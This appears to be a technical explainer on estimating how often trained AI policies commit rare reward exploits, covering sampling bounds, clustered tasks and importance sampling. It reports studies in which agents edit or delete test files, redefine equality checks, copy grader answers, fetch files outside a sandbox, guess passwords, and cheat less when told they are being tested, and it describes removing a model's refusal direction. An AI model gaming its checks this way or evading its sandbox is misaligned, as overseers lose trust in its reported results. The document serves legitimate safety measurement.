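# Estimating how often a trained policy will hit a rare reward exploit from limited rollouts

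## Reward exploits and the rate to be estimated

A reward exploit is behaviour that earns a trained AI system its reward without doing what the task intended. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, or sometimes cheating. Some exploits turn up in any short test, but others are so rare that a test of a few thousand runs will probably show none, even though a widely used system may commit several a day. Estimating how often the rare ones happen resembles older statistical problems, such as estimating the prevalence of rare diseases or the accident rate of commercial aircraft, both mentioned in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). Better training, if anything, makes the problem harder, because the rarer an exploit is, the more runs it takes to catch one. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the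 newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

A *policy* is a trained system that chooses actions or text. A *rollout* is one complete run of the policy on one task. The *reward* is the rollout's score, usually from an automatic check.

### A coding agent and its tests

For example, a coding agent (a language model that can read, edit and run files) might start in a directory with a problem statement, an empty template for its program, a file of test cases and a script, test.py, that runs the program on those cases. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The designers wanted a correct program, and on nearly every rollout the agent either writes one or tries and fails. But about once in 100,000 rollouts, it edits test.py so that any program passes, and receives the reward.

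The rate in this example is invented, but the set-up is real. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built almost exactly this directory for 154 hard programming problems and saw agents write the expected answers straight into their programs. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests to contradict the written specification, so any pass had to be a cheat. Some agents edited the tests. Others redefined the equality operator so that every comparison came out true, or counted the calls to a function so that it could return different answers to the same input. Making the test files read-only stopped the edits but not the other tricks. The exploit rate has to include all of these routes to the same undeserved reward.

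### Defining the exploit rate

Let D be a stated distribution over tasks, for instance the programming jobs that users send in a given month. For a single task x, let p(x) be the probability that one rollout on x contains an exploit. The exploit rate p is the average of p(x) over tasks:

p = E over x from D [ E over rollouts y on x [ I(y) ] ] = Σ D(x) · p(x)

Here E means the average, and I(y) is 1 if rollout y contains an exploit and 0 otherwise. We need the inner average because the policy is random. A language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same task can produce a legitimate program on one rollout and a doctored test file on the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call p(x) the *elicitation probability* of the query x.

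An exploit rate is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution D it was measured on. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of impossible tasks and 2.9% of another. On a third set, stricter instructions cut the same model's rate from 92% to 1%. Anyone reporting an exploit rate therefore has to fix the tasks, the prompt and the agent's tools.

The denominator can differ too. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) computes a hacking rate only on the examples where hacking is possible, which in two of its settings is half of them. If a model cheats on 40% of that half and cannot cheat on the rest, its exploit rate over all the examples is 20%. The definition of a run can also differ. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, let agents play several text games in a row with their memory intact, and count the whole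 sequence as hacked if any game in it was. If each of three independent games has a 1% chance of being hacked, the sequence has about a 3% chance.

The *judge* is the test, person or model that decides I(y). Because the estimate is a count of what the judge flags, it covers only exploits that the judge can recognise, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Roth and colleagues plant their own loopholes, such as a hidden file with the solution, and their software detects with certainty when an agent uses one, but it does not count the use of loopholes they did not plant. Gabor and colleagues checked every flagged run by hand but only a sample of the others, so they describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds.

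Some rollouts are hard to classify even when everything in them can be observed. In six runs of *EvilGenie*, Google's Gemini agent deleted test.py, but its program was correct each time. Gabor and colleagues attributed the deletions to training in tidying up and classified them as other misbehaviour. *Incident-Arena* (2026) uses a model as judge to give each rollout a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A rollout counts as an attempt at 0.3 and as an exploit at 0.85, and an exploit counts as successful only if it also earned the reward. The same rollouts therefore give three rates. For the coding agent, p is the rate of successful exploits, so a rollout in which the agent botches its edit of test.py and the tests still fail is an attempt and does not count towards p.

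Narrowing the judge to one kind of exploit lowers the measured rate further. The research group EleutherAI tested a model on coding problems with deliberately weak checks and, at the earliest stage of its training, saw two exploits of different types in around 10,000 attempts. A judge built for only one of those types would have missed the other exploit.

### Few tasks, or few rollouts

An exploit can be rare because few tasks trigger it, or because it seldom occurs even on the tasks that can trigger it. The average p does not distinguish between these cases. Each row of the table below describes a coding agent with an exploit rate of exactly 1 in 100,000. The last two columns give the chance of seeing at least one exploit in a test of 100,000 rollouts, first with a new task for every rollout, then with 1,000 tasks repeated 100 times each.

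| Tasks that can trigger the exploit | Chance per rollout on those tasks | 100,000 tasks, once each | 1,000 tasks, 100 times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | 47% |
| All | 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 63% |

The top row might describe an agent that tampers with the tests whenever they contain one particular contradiction. Repeating tasks barely helps to estimate this agent's exploit rate. In 99 cases out of 100, the sample of 1,000 tasks does not include the contradiction, and the evaluation finds no exploits. In the remaining case, it finds at least 100 and puts the rate at 1 in 1,000 or more, which is at least a hundred times too high. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many evaluations, but no single estimate would be close to it. In the bottom row, the agent has the same tiny chance of a lapse on every task, so repeating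 tasks does not make the estimate less accurate.

Real systems show both kinds of rarity. In *EvilGenie*, nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous, mostly because the checker accepted only one of several valid answers. OpenAI's Codex agent hardcoded test cases on four of those nine and on one of the other 145. Removing the ambiguous problems would have lowered the measured hardcoding rate from 3.2% to 0.7% with no change in the agent.

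Asking a model the same question thousands of times can reveal failures that are rare within a single task. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this with 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They studied harmful answers rather than reward exploits, but the statistical problem is the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when they drew 10,000 random answers to each. Tasks that look alike to a person can also have very different probabilities of a harmful answer. For Phi-4, they estimated this probability at about one in a million for one question about spreading xenophobia, and at 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

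Most studies address one kind of rarity at a time. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, hold the prompt fixed and estimate p(x), while noting that the risk in deployment may be an average over many prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) traces a separate line of work to Wu and Hilton, who made the input random and the model's response deterministic. An estimate of p for the coding agent must average over both the inputs and the model's random responses, and a precise estimate of p(x) for one task may be a poor estimate of p.

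### From one rollout to a million

Suppose that users run the coding agent N times, each time on a fresh task from D and independently of the other runs. Each run is free of exploits with probability 1 − p, so all N are free of them with probability (1 − p)^N, and

chance of at least one exploit in N uses = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 in 100,000 and the policy is used a million times a day, the expected number of exploits is N × p, or ten a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 99.995%. A test of 3,000 rollouts before release would have had about a 3% chance of showing any. Rates of this order occur in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks during internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of 0.01%, a million completions would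 contain about 100 such cases.

The expected number of exploits is close to the chance of at least one only while both are small. Over 100,000 uses, the coding agent's expected count is 1, but the chance of at least one exploit is 63%, because some batches contain two or three and others none. Angell and colleagues equate the two in a footnote about a million queries at a rate of one in a million, where the correct chance is also 63%.

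The formula also applies only when the tasks are fresh. For a known list of tasks, Jones and colleagues multiply the chances of a clean run on each task and subtract the product from 1, so the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)). If one user runs a single task N times, the chance is 1 − (1 − p(x))^N, and the overall p may be almost useless for predicting it. For example, with the agent in the top row of the table, a user who has the contradictory test will see an exploit on every run, while other users will never see one.

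Runs are also not independent if the model remembers earlier ones. Roth and colleagues gave three models ten games of Wordle in a row and found that a model that had hacked once was almost certain to hack again. The expected number of exploits is still N × p, as long as p is the average rate over all those runs, but the exploits are concentrated in fewer sequences, so more users see none and a few see many.

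A "rate per task" can mean several things. It may be p(x) for one task, or the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is an exploit, which grows with k even when the policy stays the same. Jones and colleagues instead use the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. An agent with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an exploit on every task scores zero at any threshold above that probability, yet it still produces about ten exploits a day at a million daily uses.

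### Errors in orders of magnitude

The error relative to p matters more than the absolute error. An estimate of zero for the coding agent would be wrong by only 0.00001, but it would be useless for planning around ten exploits a day. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a hundred exploits a day, and an estimate of 1 in 10 million would mean one every ten days. An operator could reasonably have a person read every flagged run at the higher rate and do nothing at the lower one.

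Plain relative error, the difference between estimate and truth divided by the truth, penalizes underestimates too little, and those are the dangerous errors for safety. An estimate ten times too high has a relative error of 9, while one ten times too low has a relative error of only 0.9, and even an estimate of zero has a relative error of only 1. Researchers therefore tend to compare logarithms. The log error, |log₁₀(estimate) − log₁₀(p)|, is 1 for a tenfold miss in either direction and 2 for a hundredfold miss. Yang and colleagues report the log error that 95% of repeated estimates stay within, because an average over a limited number of repeats can easily miss the rare, very large errors.

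Plain counting usually returns zero when the budget is small, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Angell and colleagues therefore raise every estimate below one in a million to that value and leave out the queries for which their reference count was zero. Some fix like this is unavoidable, but the choice of floor affects the average error, and the omitted queries are the ones with the rarest behaviour.

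### Finding, estimating and bounding

An engineer reading logs may find one rollout in which the coding agent rewrote test.py. She can repair the test harness, and if the task came from D and the policy was the one in use, she knows that p is greater than zero. But she does not know how soon to expect another case. Testing with prompts designed to provoke the exploit can produce more examples but does not establish how often it occurs, as Yang and colleagues point out about adversarial testing in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) likewise treats the best-known published cases, collected by the evaluation group METR, as examples of frontier models gaming their tests under particular tasks, not as a measure of how common the behaviour is.

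Suppose she then runs the agent on 200,000 fresh tasks and the judge flags two rollouts. Her best single estimate of the rate is 1 in 100,000, but the true rate could be higher or lower. An *upper bound* is a value that the true rate lies below with stated confidence, under stated assumptions. If the rollouts are independent, the standard calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 100,000, or about thirty exploits a day at a million uses a day.

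Different decisions require an example, an estimate or an upper bound. One example is enough to justify fixing the harness, and an estimate is enough to decide how many reviewers to hire. EleutherAI describes using the exploit rate to judge whether a training run is safe: if the rate is so low that the expected number of exploits in the entire run is far less than one, the run is very unlikely to produce a policy that exploits the reward habitually. This argument requires an upper bound, because an estimate that was a thousand times too low would make a dangerous run look safe.

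## Counting exploits in ordinary rollouts

The simplest way to estimate an exploit rate is *plain sampling*, also known as naive Monte Carlo. The evaluator draws n tasks from D, runs the unmodified *target policy* (the policy whose exploit rate she wants to know) once on each, and divides the number of exploits, k, by n. On average, k/n equals p. She doesn't have to guess in advance which exploits the agent might find, because any exploit the judge recognises is counted. However, this method can take many rollouts.

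### After a clean test

Suppose that n independent rollouts contain no exploits. The estimate k/n is then zero, but a policy with a small positive rate would often pass the same test. A policy with rate p passes with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

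The last step uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

After 3,000 rollouts with no exploits, the upper bound on the exploit rate is 1 in 1,000. The coding agent's true rate is 1 in 100,000, so it gets through 3,000 rollouts without an exploit 97% of the time. The bound is then correct but a hundred times the true rate.

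Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean rollouts, and this agent has a 5% chance of producing them. An agent with a tenth of its exploit rate has a 74% chance. To have a good chance of proving a bound, an evaluator therefore needs a policy whose true rate is well below it. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a self-driving car must be tested to demonstrate its safety.

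The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean result would occur less than one time in twenty. Calculating the probability that this agent's rate is below 3/n would also require specifying how plausible each rate was before the test, and the answer need not be 95%.

### When a few exploits appear

If the judge flags k rollouts, the usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Let X be the number of exploits in n independent rollouts. The two ends of the 95% interval solve

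P(X ≤ k, if the rate is p_upper) = 0.025

P(X ≥ k, if the rate is p_lower) = 0.025

So p_upper is the rate at which a count as low as k would be a 1-in-40 surprise, and p_lower is the rate at which a count as high as k would be. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for every p and n, and it is usually a little wider than necessary. When exploits are rare, each end is close to a constant divided by n:

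| Exploits seen | 95% interval (divide by n) | Upper end ÷ lower end | One-sided 95% upper bound (divide by n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | – | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 220 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 4 | 17.0 |

Papers usually print the two-sided interval, which is why a published bound after zero exploits is often nearer 3.7/n than 3/n.

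Observing one exploit barely determines the order of magnitude of its rate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an outside tester who let the model submit code to a compiler outside its sandbox, the isolated computer it was supposed to stay in. In one of "thousands of trials", the model wrote code that fetched files from outside the sandbox during compilation. If there were 3,000 trials, the interval for the exploit rate runs from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540.

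### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability that the rate is below some value. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the test. The most convenient prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, because after k exploits in n rollouts the updated distribution is also a beta, with parameters a + k and b + n − k.

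The table shows the result of 3,000 clean rollouts under four priors. The uniform prior is the beta distribution with a = b = 1, and the Jeffreys prior, a common default, has a = b = ½. The log-uniform priors give equal probability to every factor of ten, so a rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 is as plausible beforehand as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

| Prior | Median after the test | 95% upper bound |
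|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Log-uniform, from 1 in 100 million to 1 | 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Log-uniform, from 1 in a trillion to 1 | 1 in 73 million | 1 in 11,000 |

The upper bounds differ by a factor of about ten and the medians by a factor of about 17,000. The last two priors differ only in the smallest rate they include. That choice changes the median a hundredfold, even though 3,000 rollouts provide no evidence about it. After a test with no exploits, a Bayesian estimate therefore mostly reflects the prior. The prior quickly matters less once exploits are observed. After ten exploits in a million rollouts, all four priors give an upper bound between 15.7 and 17.0 per million.

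### The cost of an estimate

The variance of k/n is p(1 − p)/n. Dividing its square root by p gives the relative standard error, r:

r = √((1 − p) / (n·p)) ≈ 1/√(n·p)

n ≈ 1/(p·r²)

Estimating p with a relative standard error of r requires an expected number of exploits, n·p, of about 1/r². A 20% error therefore requires about 25 exploits, and a 10% error about 100, however rare the exploit is. For the coding agent, where p is 1 in 100,000, a 20% error requires about 2.5 million rollouts.

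Counting exploits on this scale is practical when the rollouts are short answers. Angell and colleagues drew about three million for their 313 harmful requests. Agent runs cost far more. Thaman (2026) estimates in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that each costs $5 to $50 on frontier models, so 2.5 million would cost between $12.5 million and $125 million. A policy used a million times a day produces that many rollouts in two and a half days, but the count then comes only after deployment, and the judge still has to examine every rollout.

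The formula requires p, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. She can instead keep sampling until she has seen a fixed number of exploits. If she stops at the 25th exploit, on rollout N, then 24/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p. This method fixes the precision in advance, but not the number of rollouts.

### Repeated tasks

Evaluators often run 100 tasks 100 times each, because writing tasks is harder than running them. This gives 10,000 rollouts, but not 10,000 independent ones, because rollouts on the same task share its elicitation probability p(x). With T tasks and m rollouts on each, the variance of a single task's average has two parts. The randomness of individual rollouts shrinks as m grows, while the variation of p(x) between tasks does not. Let ρ be the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

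ρ = Var[p(x)] / (p(1 − p))

variance of the estimate = p(1 − p)/(T·m) × [1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. For the 100-by-100 grid, it is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 if ρ is 0.1, so the 10,000 rollouts give about as much information as 920 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they give about as much as 200.

For a rare exploit that only a few tasks can trigger, ρ is roughly the chance of the exploit on those tasks. In the earlier example, one task in 1,000 can trigger the coding agent's exploit, and the exploit happens in 1% of rollouts on that task. ρ is then about 0.01, so running each task 100 times only halves the value of each rollout. If the exploit happens every time on the tasks that can trigger it, ρ is 1 and the repetitions add no information.

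ρ is rarely known when a test comes out clean, but one bound holds for any ρ. The chance that all m rollouts on a random task are clean is the average of (1 − p(x))^m over tasks. For a given p, this average is largest when every task either always produces the exploit or never does, in which case it equals 1 − p. So T tasks all come out clean with probability at most (1 − p)^T, which gives an upper bound on p of 3/T. For 100 tasks with 100 rollouts each, the bound is 3%, 100 times the 0.03% bound for 10,000 independent rollouts.

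The lower figure is still valid if the evaluator only wants the average rate on those 100 tasks. Repeating the tasks becomes a problem when she uses the result to predict what the agent will do on new ones.

Anthropic's tests of prompt injection (hostile instructions placed in material that an agent reads) show how large the difference can be. The tests made ten attempts in each of 110 browser environments, and the system card counts both attempts and environments. Without extra safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, all of them in ten environments. The design effect is between about 2.8 and 7.3, depending on how the successes were spread over those ten, so the 1,100 attempts gave about as much information as 150 to 400 independent ones. With the strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. That supports an upper bound of 0.27% for attempts on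 these environments, but 2.7% for new environments of the same kind.

### Rates on benchmarks

Thaman ran 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up programs. All of these tasks had honest solutions, unlike those in *ImpossibleBench*. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50 MB log. It found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them out in two steps, while an honest solution takes about eight.

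The exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from its base model. DeepSeek-V3, which shares that base model but was trained differently afterward, had a rate of 0.6%. The intervals for the two DeepSeek models are far apart (0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero), so a few hundred observations were enough to show that their rates differ.

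These samples are too small to say much about the rates reported as zero. Thaman gives an upper bound of 1.3%, which is the two-sided figure for about 275 observations, the number implied by the design's 240 separately scored steps and 35 chains of linked steps. The one-sided bound would be 1.1%. But the 240 steps come from only 40 task instances, and if steps within an instance tended to be exploited together, the one-sided bound would rise to about 3.9%, based on 40 instances and 35 chains. Some of the published rates are also hard to reconcile with these counts. DeepSeek-V3's rate on the data-cleaning jobs is 0.4%, but a single exploit among 60 steps would be 1.7%, so the published rate probably involves some unexplained averaging or weighting.

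Exploit rates also rose from zero on harder versions of the same jobs, where successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose to 1.8% and Opus 4.5's to 1.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but the rate went up for all 13 models. Sonnet 4.5's new rate is above the 1.3% upper bound from the standard jobs, but this doesn't contradict the bound, which applies only to the distribution of tasks used to calculate it.

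Exploits were also more common in longer chains. The rate was low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, and jumped at five. Longer chains offer more opportunities for exploits, so some increase is expected, but Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first whose result the agent cannot check. Each model ran only five chains of each length, so the evidence for the jump comes from pooling the models.

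Making the environment harder to exploit, for example by removing answer files and moving the grader out of reach, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). The published interval for this reduction, 4.8 to 6.6 percentage points, is about what 13 × 275 independent observations in each condition would give, so it probably doesn't account for clustering. The effect is large enough that a wider interval would hardly matter.

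Errors by the judge matter more as exploits become rarer. Thaman's judge was a set of fixed rules, and a manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits. By the rule of three, up to 5.8% of unflagged runs could still contain one, which is higher than the exploit rate measured for eight of the 13 models. False alarms are an even greater problem. If a judge wrongly flags one honest rollout in 1,000, a test of the coding agent will produce about a hundred false alarms for every real exploit.

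In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models one attempt at each of 38 research tasks, without asking them to cheat. All 17 exploited at least three tasks. The exploit rate was 30.5% on open-ended research tasks, such as writing a report or evaluating a model, and 2.9% on tasks that required a specific working artifact, such as a faster encryption program. In one open-ended task, the agent had to build the evaluation used to judge its own result, and every model that ran the task exploited this.

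Huang and colleagues found that the task explained much more of the variation than the model did, so different models' results on the same task are not independent. If the roughly 340 pairs of a model and an open-ended task were independent, the margin of error on the 30.5% would be about 5 percentage points. If all models behaved alike on each task, there would be only 20 independent observations and the margin would be about 20 points. The true margin for new tasks of this kind is somewhere in between. Even so, the gap between the two types of task is too large to be due to chance in which tasks they chose.

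Cheating is more strongly clustered by environment in a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured an average cheating rate of about 10% on an unfinished benchmark. The rate was close to zero in almost every environment, and two environments accounted for most of the average. Without those two, the benchmark would have made the model look almost perfectly honest.

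If a policy behaves better when it recognises a test, the count from the test will be too low for ordinary use. More rollouts will not fix this, and the interval around the count will not account for the error. The same post reports that in one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of rollouts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on an artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

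### Rates in a system card

Anthropic also counts exploits during training. Claude Opus 4.8 examined a sample of episodes from every step of Mythos 5.1's training for attempts to obtain answers or hidden tests. On a large family of coding environments, about 0.06% of episodes contained cheating that earned a reward, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common. On environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, Opus 4.8 flagged them in 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

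The card gives error bars but not the number of episodes. Estimating a rate of 0.06% with a relative standard error of 20% would take about 42,000 independent episodes. The figure is also an average over all of training, so it covers many versions of the policy, although Anthropic reports that the rate stayed roughly stable.

Another classifier was used to detect misuse of credentials, such as passwords the model should not have had. It never flagged Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of older environments, where every other model's rate was below 0.01%. We can't calculate an upper bound on Mythos 5.1's rate there without the number of episodes. A bound of 0.01% would require 30,000 independent episodes with no flags. The classifier flagged Mythos 5.1 in 0.43% of episodes across all of the model's training environments, including newer ones.

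On new tasks that required operating a computer through its graphical interface, Mythos 5.1's rate of reward hacking was around 15%, about 250 times its rate in the coding environments. When such a task began with a login screen but gave no password, the model tried to guess the password in every rollout. Anthropic traced this to training environments that had rewarded guessing.

The card's broadest test is an automated audit in which another model probes the target in about 2,100 scenarios over about 4,100 sessions. A behaviour that never appeared in that audit could still occur in 1 in 1,400 sessions of this kind, or 1 in 700 if each scenario counts as only one observation. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of sessions, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

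## Importance sampling with a modified policy

Estimating the exploit rate by counting takes many rollouts because almost none contain an exploit. An evaluator who can alter the policy can make exploits common, for example by retraining the coding agent until it edits test.py in half of its rollouts. *Importance sampling* then uses the altered agent's rollouts to estimate the original agent's exploit rate. It requires the probability of each rollout under both policies, which anyone with the models' weights can calculate from their token probabilities.

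Let π(y) be the probability of rollout y under the target policy, and q(y) its probability under the altered policy, the *proposal*. The evaluator draws n rollouts from the proposal and calculates

estimate = (1/n) · Σ w(yᵢ) · I(yᵢ), with w(y) = π(y) / q(y)

The ratio w(y) is the *importance weight*. If the proposal produces an exploit 1,000 times as often as the target policy does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an exploit.

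The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals p on average. Under the proposal, the average of a single term is

Σ q(y) · [π(y) / q(y)] · I(y) = Σ π(y) · I(y) = p

where the sums run over all possible rollouts. The q(y) cancels only where it is above zero, so the proposal must be able to produce every exploit that the target policy can produce. Any exploit it can never produce drops out of the sum, and more rollouts will not bring it back.

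The same formula works when the tasks are random. If the evaluator draws tasks from D under both policies, D(x) appears in both π and q and cancels. The probabilities of the environment's responses, such as the output of a test run, also cancel because they are the same after the same actions, whichever policy took them, so the weight depends only on the policy's own tokens.

### The ideal proposal

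One proposal would give the exact answer from a single rollout:

q*(y) = π(y) · I(y) / p

The ideal proposal samples only the target policy's exploits, with their relative frequencies unchanged. Every rollout from it has weight p, the target policy's exploit probability, so the estimate has no variance. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calls such a proposal "perfect, but unattainable" because its formula contains p, which is unknown.

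Building q* one token at a time does not avoid the problem. At each position, the evaluator would have to multiply the probability of each possible next token by the chance that an exploit eventually follows. Calculating that chance requires summing over all possible continuations, and Yang and colleagues note that GPT-2 can write about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Before the first token, the chance of an exploit is p itself, which is what the evaluator is trying to estimate.

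A practical proposal can produce too few exploits, or it can produce them in the wrong proportions. Let h be the proposal's own exploit rate. Yang and colleagues write the variance of the estimate as

variance = (p²/n) · [ (1 − h)/h + χ²/h ]

The first term in the brackets measures the scarcity of exploits and shrinks as h rises. The second measures how unevenly the proposal has amplified them. If q_E(y) is the proposal's distribution among its own exploits, then

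χ² = Σ q*(y)² / q_E(y) − 1

This is zero when the proposal makes every exploit more likely by the same factor, and very large when the proposal gives very little probability to an exploit that is common under the target policy.

Plain sampling is the special case in which h = p and χ² = 0. For the coding agent, with p at 1 in 100,000, plain sampling needs about 2.5 million rollouts for a relative standard error of 20%. A proposal that exploits in half its rollouts, and produces the different exploiting rollouts in the same relative proportions as the original policy, would need 25 rollouts for the same error.

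### A route the proposal neglects

Suppose another coding agent can pass the tests dishonestly in two ways. It edits test.py in 1 rollout in 100,000 (route A) and redefines the equality operator in 9 in 100,000 (route B), so p is 1 in 10,000. The evaluator knows only about route A and trains a proposal that takes it half the time.

| Kind of rollout | Probability under target | Probability under proposal | Weight |
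|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |
| Route B | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 9 |
| No exploit | 0.9999 | 0.49999 | 2 |

She draws 1,000 rollouts from the proposal. In 99% of such evaluations, no rollout takes route B. About 500 take route A, so the estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, a tenth of the true rate. The standard error calculated from the sample is only about 3% of the estimate, so she would report a 95% interval of roughly 0.0000094 to 0.0000106.

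In the remaining 1% of evaluations, a route B rollout usually appears once and adds 9/1,000 to the estimate, bringing it to about 0.009, or 90 times the true rate. The estimates average 0.0001, as proved, but no single estimate is close to that value.

With this proposal, χ² is about 40,000, and reaching a relative standard error of 20% would take two million rollouts, compared with 250,000 for plain sampling. The evaluator cannot detect this inefficiency from her data, because the sample variance is tiny. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn that sample variance is an unreliable guide to whether an estimate has converged.

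They also showed how large a sample importance sampling needs. The answer is roughly exp(KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q* to the proposal:

KL(q* ‖ q) = Σ q*(y) · log( q*(y) / q(y) )

In the two-route example this gives about 24,000 rollouts, which is too few because a sample of that size has only a 21% chance of including route B. The theorem is most precise when log(q*/q) is similar for most of the target policy's exploits, and here it differs greatly between the two routes. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that doesn't rely on the average: the estimate converges to p if and only if the weight of an exploit drawn from the target policy becomes negligible compared with n · p. Nine in ten of this agent's exploits have a weight of 9, so n must be much larger than 9 / 0.0001, or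 90,000.

### Effective sample size

Evaluators often check a proposal by calculating the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones in hand:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

It equals n when all the weights are the same, and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates.

A low effective sample size is a useful warning. Owen uses simulation to estimate the chance that a ten-task software project, planned to take 15 days, takes more than 70. A proposal that made every task four times as long gave an effective sample size of 4.9 from 10,000 samples, and one sample had 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, worked much better. With 200,000 samples, the effective sample size was about 7,500, and the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000 with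 a standard error of about 1%.

A high effective sample size is much less informative. In a typical evaluation of the two-route agent, the 500 or so exploits all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is the full 500. It is also about 500 across all 1,000 rollouts. If a route B rollout did appear, the effective sample size would fall to about 1 for the exploits but only to about 490 for all rollouts, because a single weight of 9 is small compared with the honest rollouts' total weight of about 1,000.

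Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, likewise argue that a large effective sample size in adaptive samplers shows only that the weights are not strongly concentrated. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that the formula's derivation relies on so many assumptions that the formula is hard to consider even a reasonable approximation. For instance, the derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to the outcomes, but the weight of a rollout that reaches the exploit depends on the route it took.

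### Long rollouts

A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of a rollout is a product with one factor per token:

w(y) = Π π(token | everything before it) / q(token | everything before it)

Small differences between the two policies therefore compound. Suppose that at every token the target policy is equally likely to choose either of two synonyms, while the proposal slightly prefers one, 52.5% to 47.5%. Each choice multiplies the weight by 0.95 or 1.05, even though the preference has nothing to do with exploits. With many samples, the effective sample size is n × 0.9975^T, where n is the number of samples and T is the number of tokens.

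| Tokens in the rollout | Effective sample size as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 10 | 98% |
| 50 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 70 billion |

A proposal that works well on short answers may be useless on an agent's full rollout. To keep the weights stable over thousands of tokens, the proposal has to match the target policy almost exactly except at the few points that lead to an exploit, where it has to differ.

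### Proposals from steering

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the 313 harmful requests described earlier, aiming to get the same probabilities from fewer than 10,000 answers per request. Drawing that many had exposed many rare failures. Even for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models by this measure, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 0.3% with a single answer to 18% with 10,000.

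Their proposal policy is the target model with its tendency to refuse partly removed. A model's *activations* are the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. The method averages the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space associated with refusing. As the proposal policy generates an answer, the method subtracts part of the activations' component along this direction at every layer. A strength setting controls how much is subtracted, from nothing at 0 to the whole component at 1.

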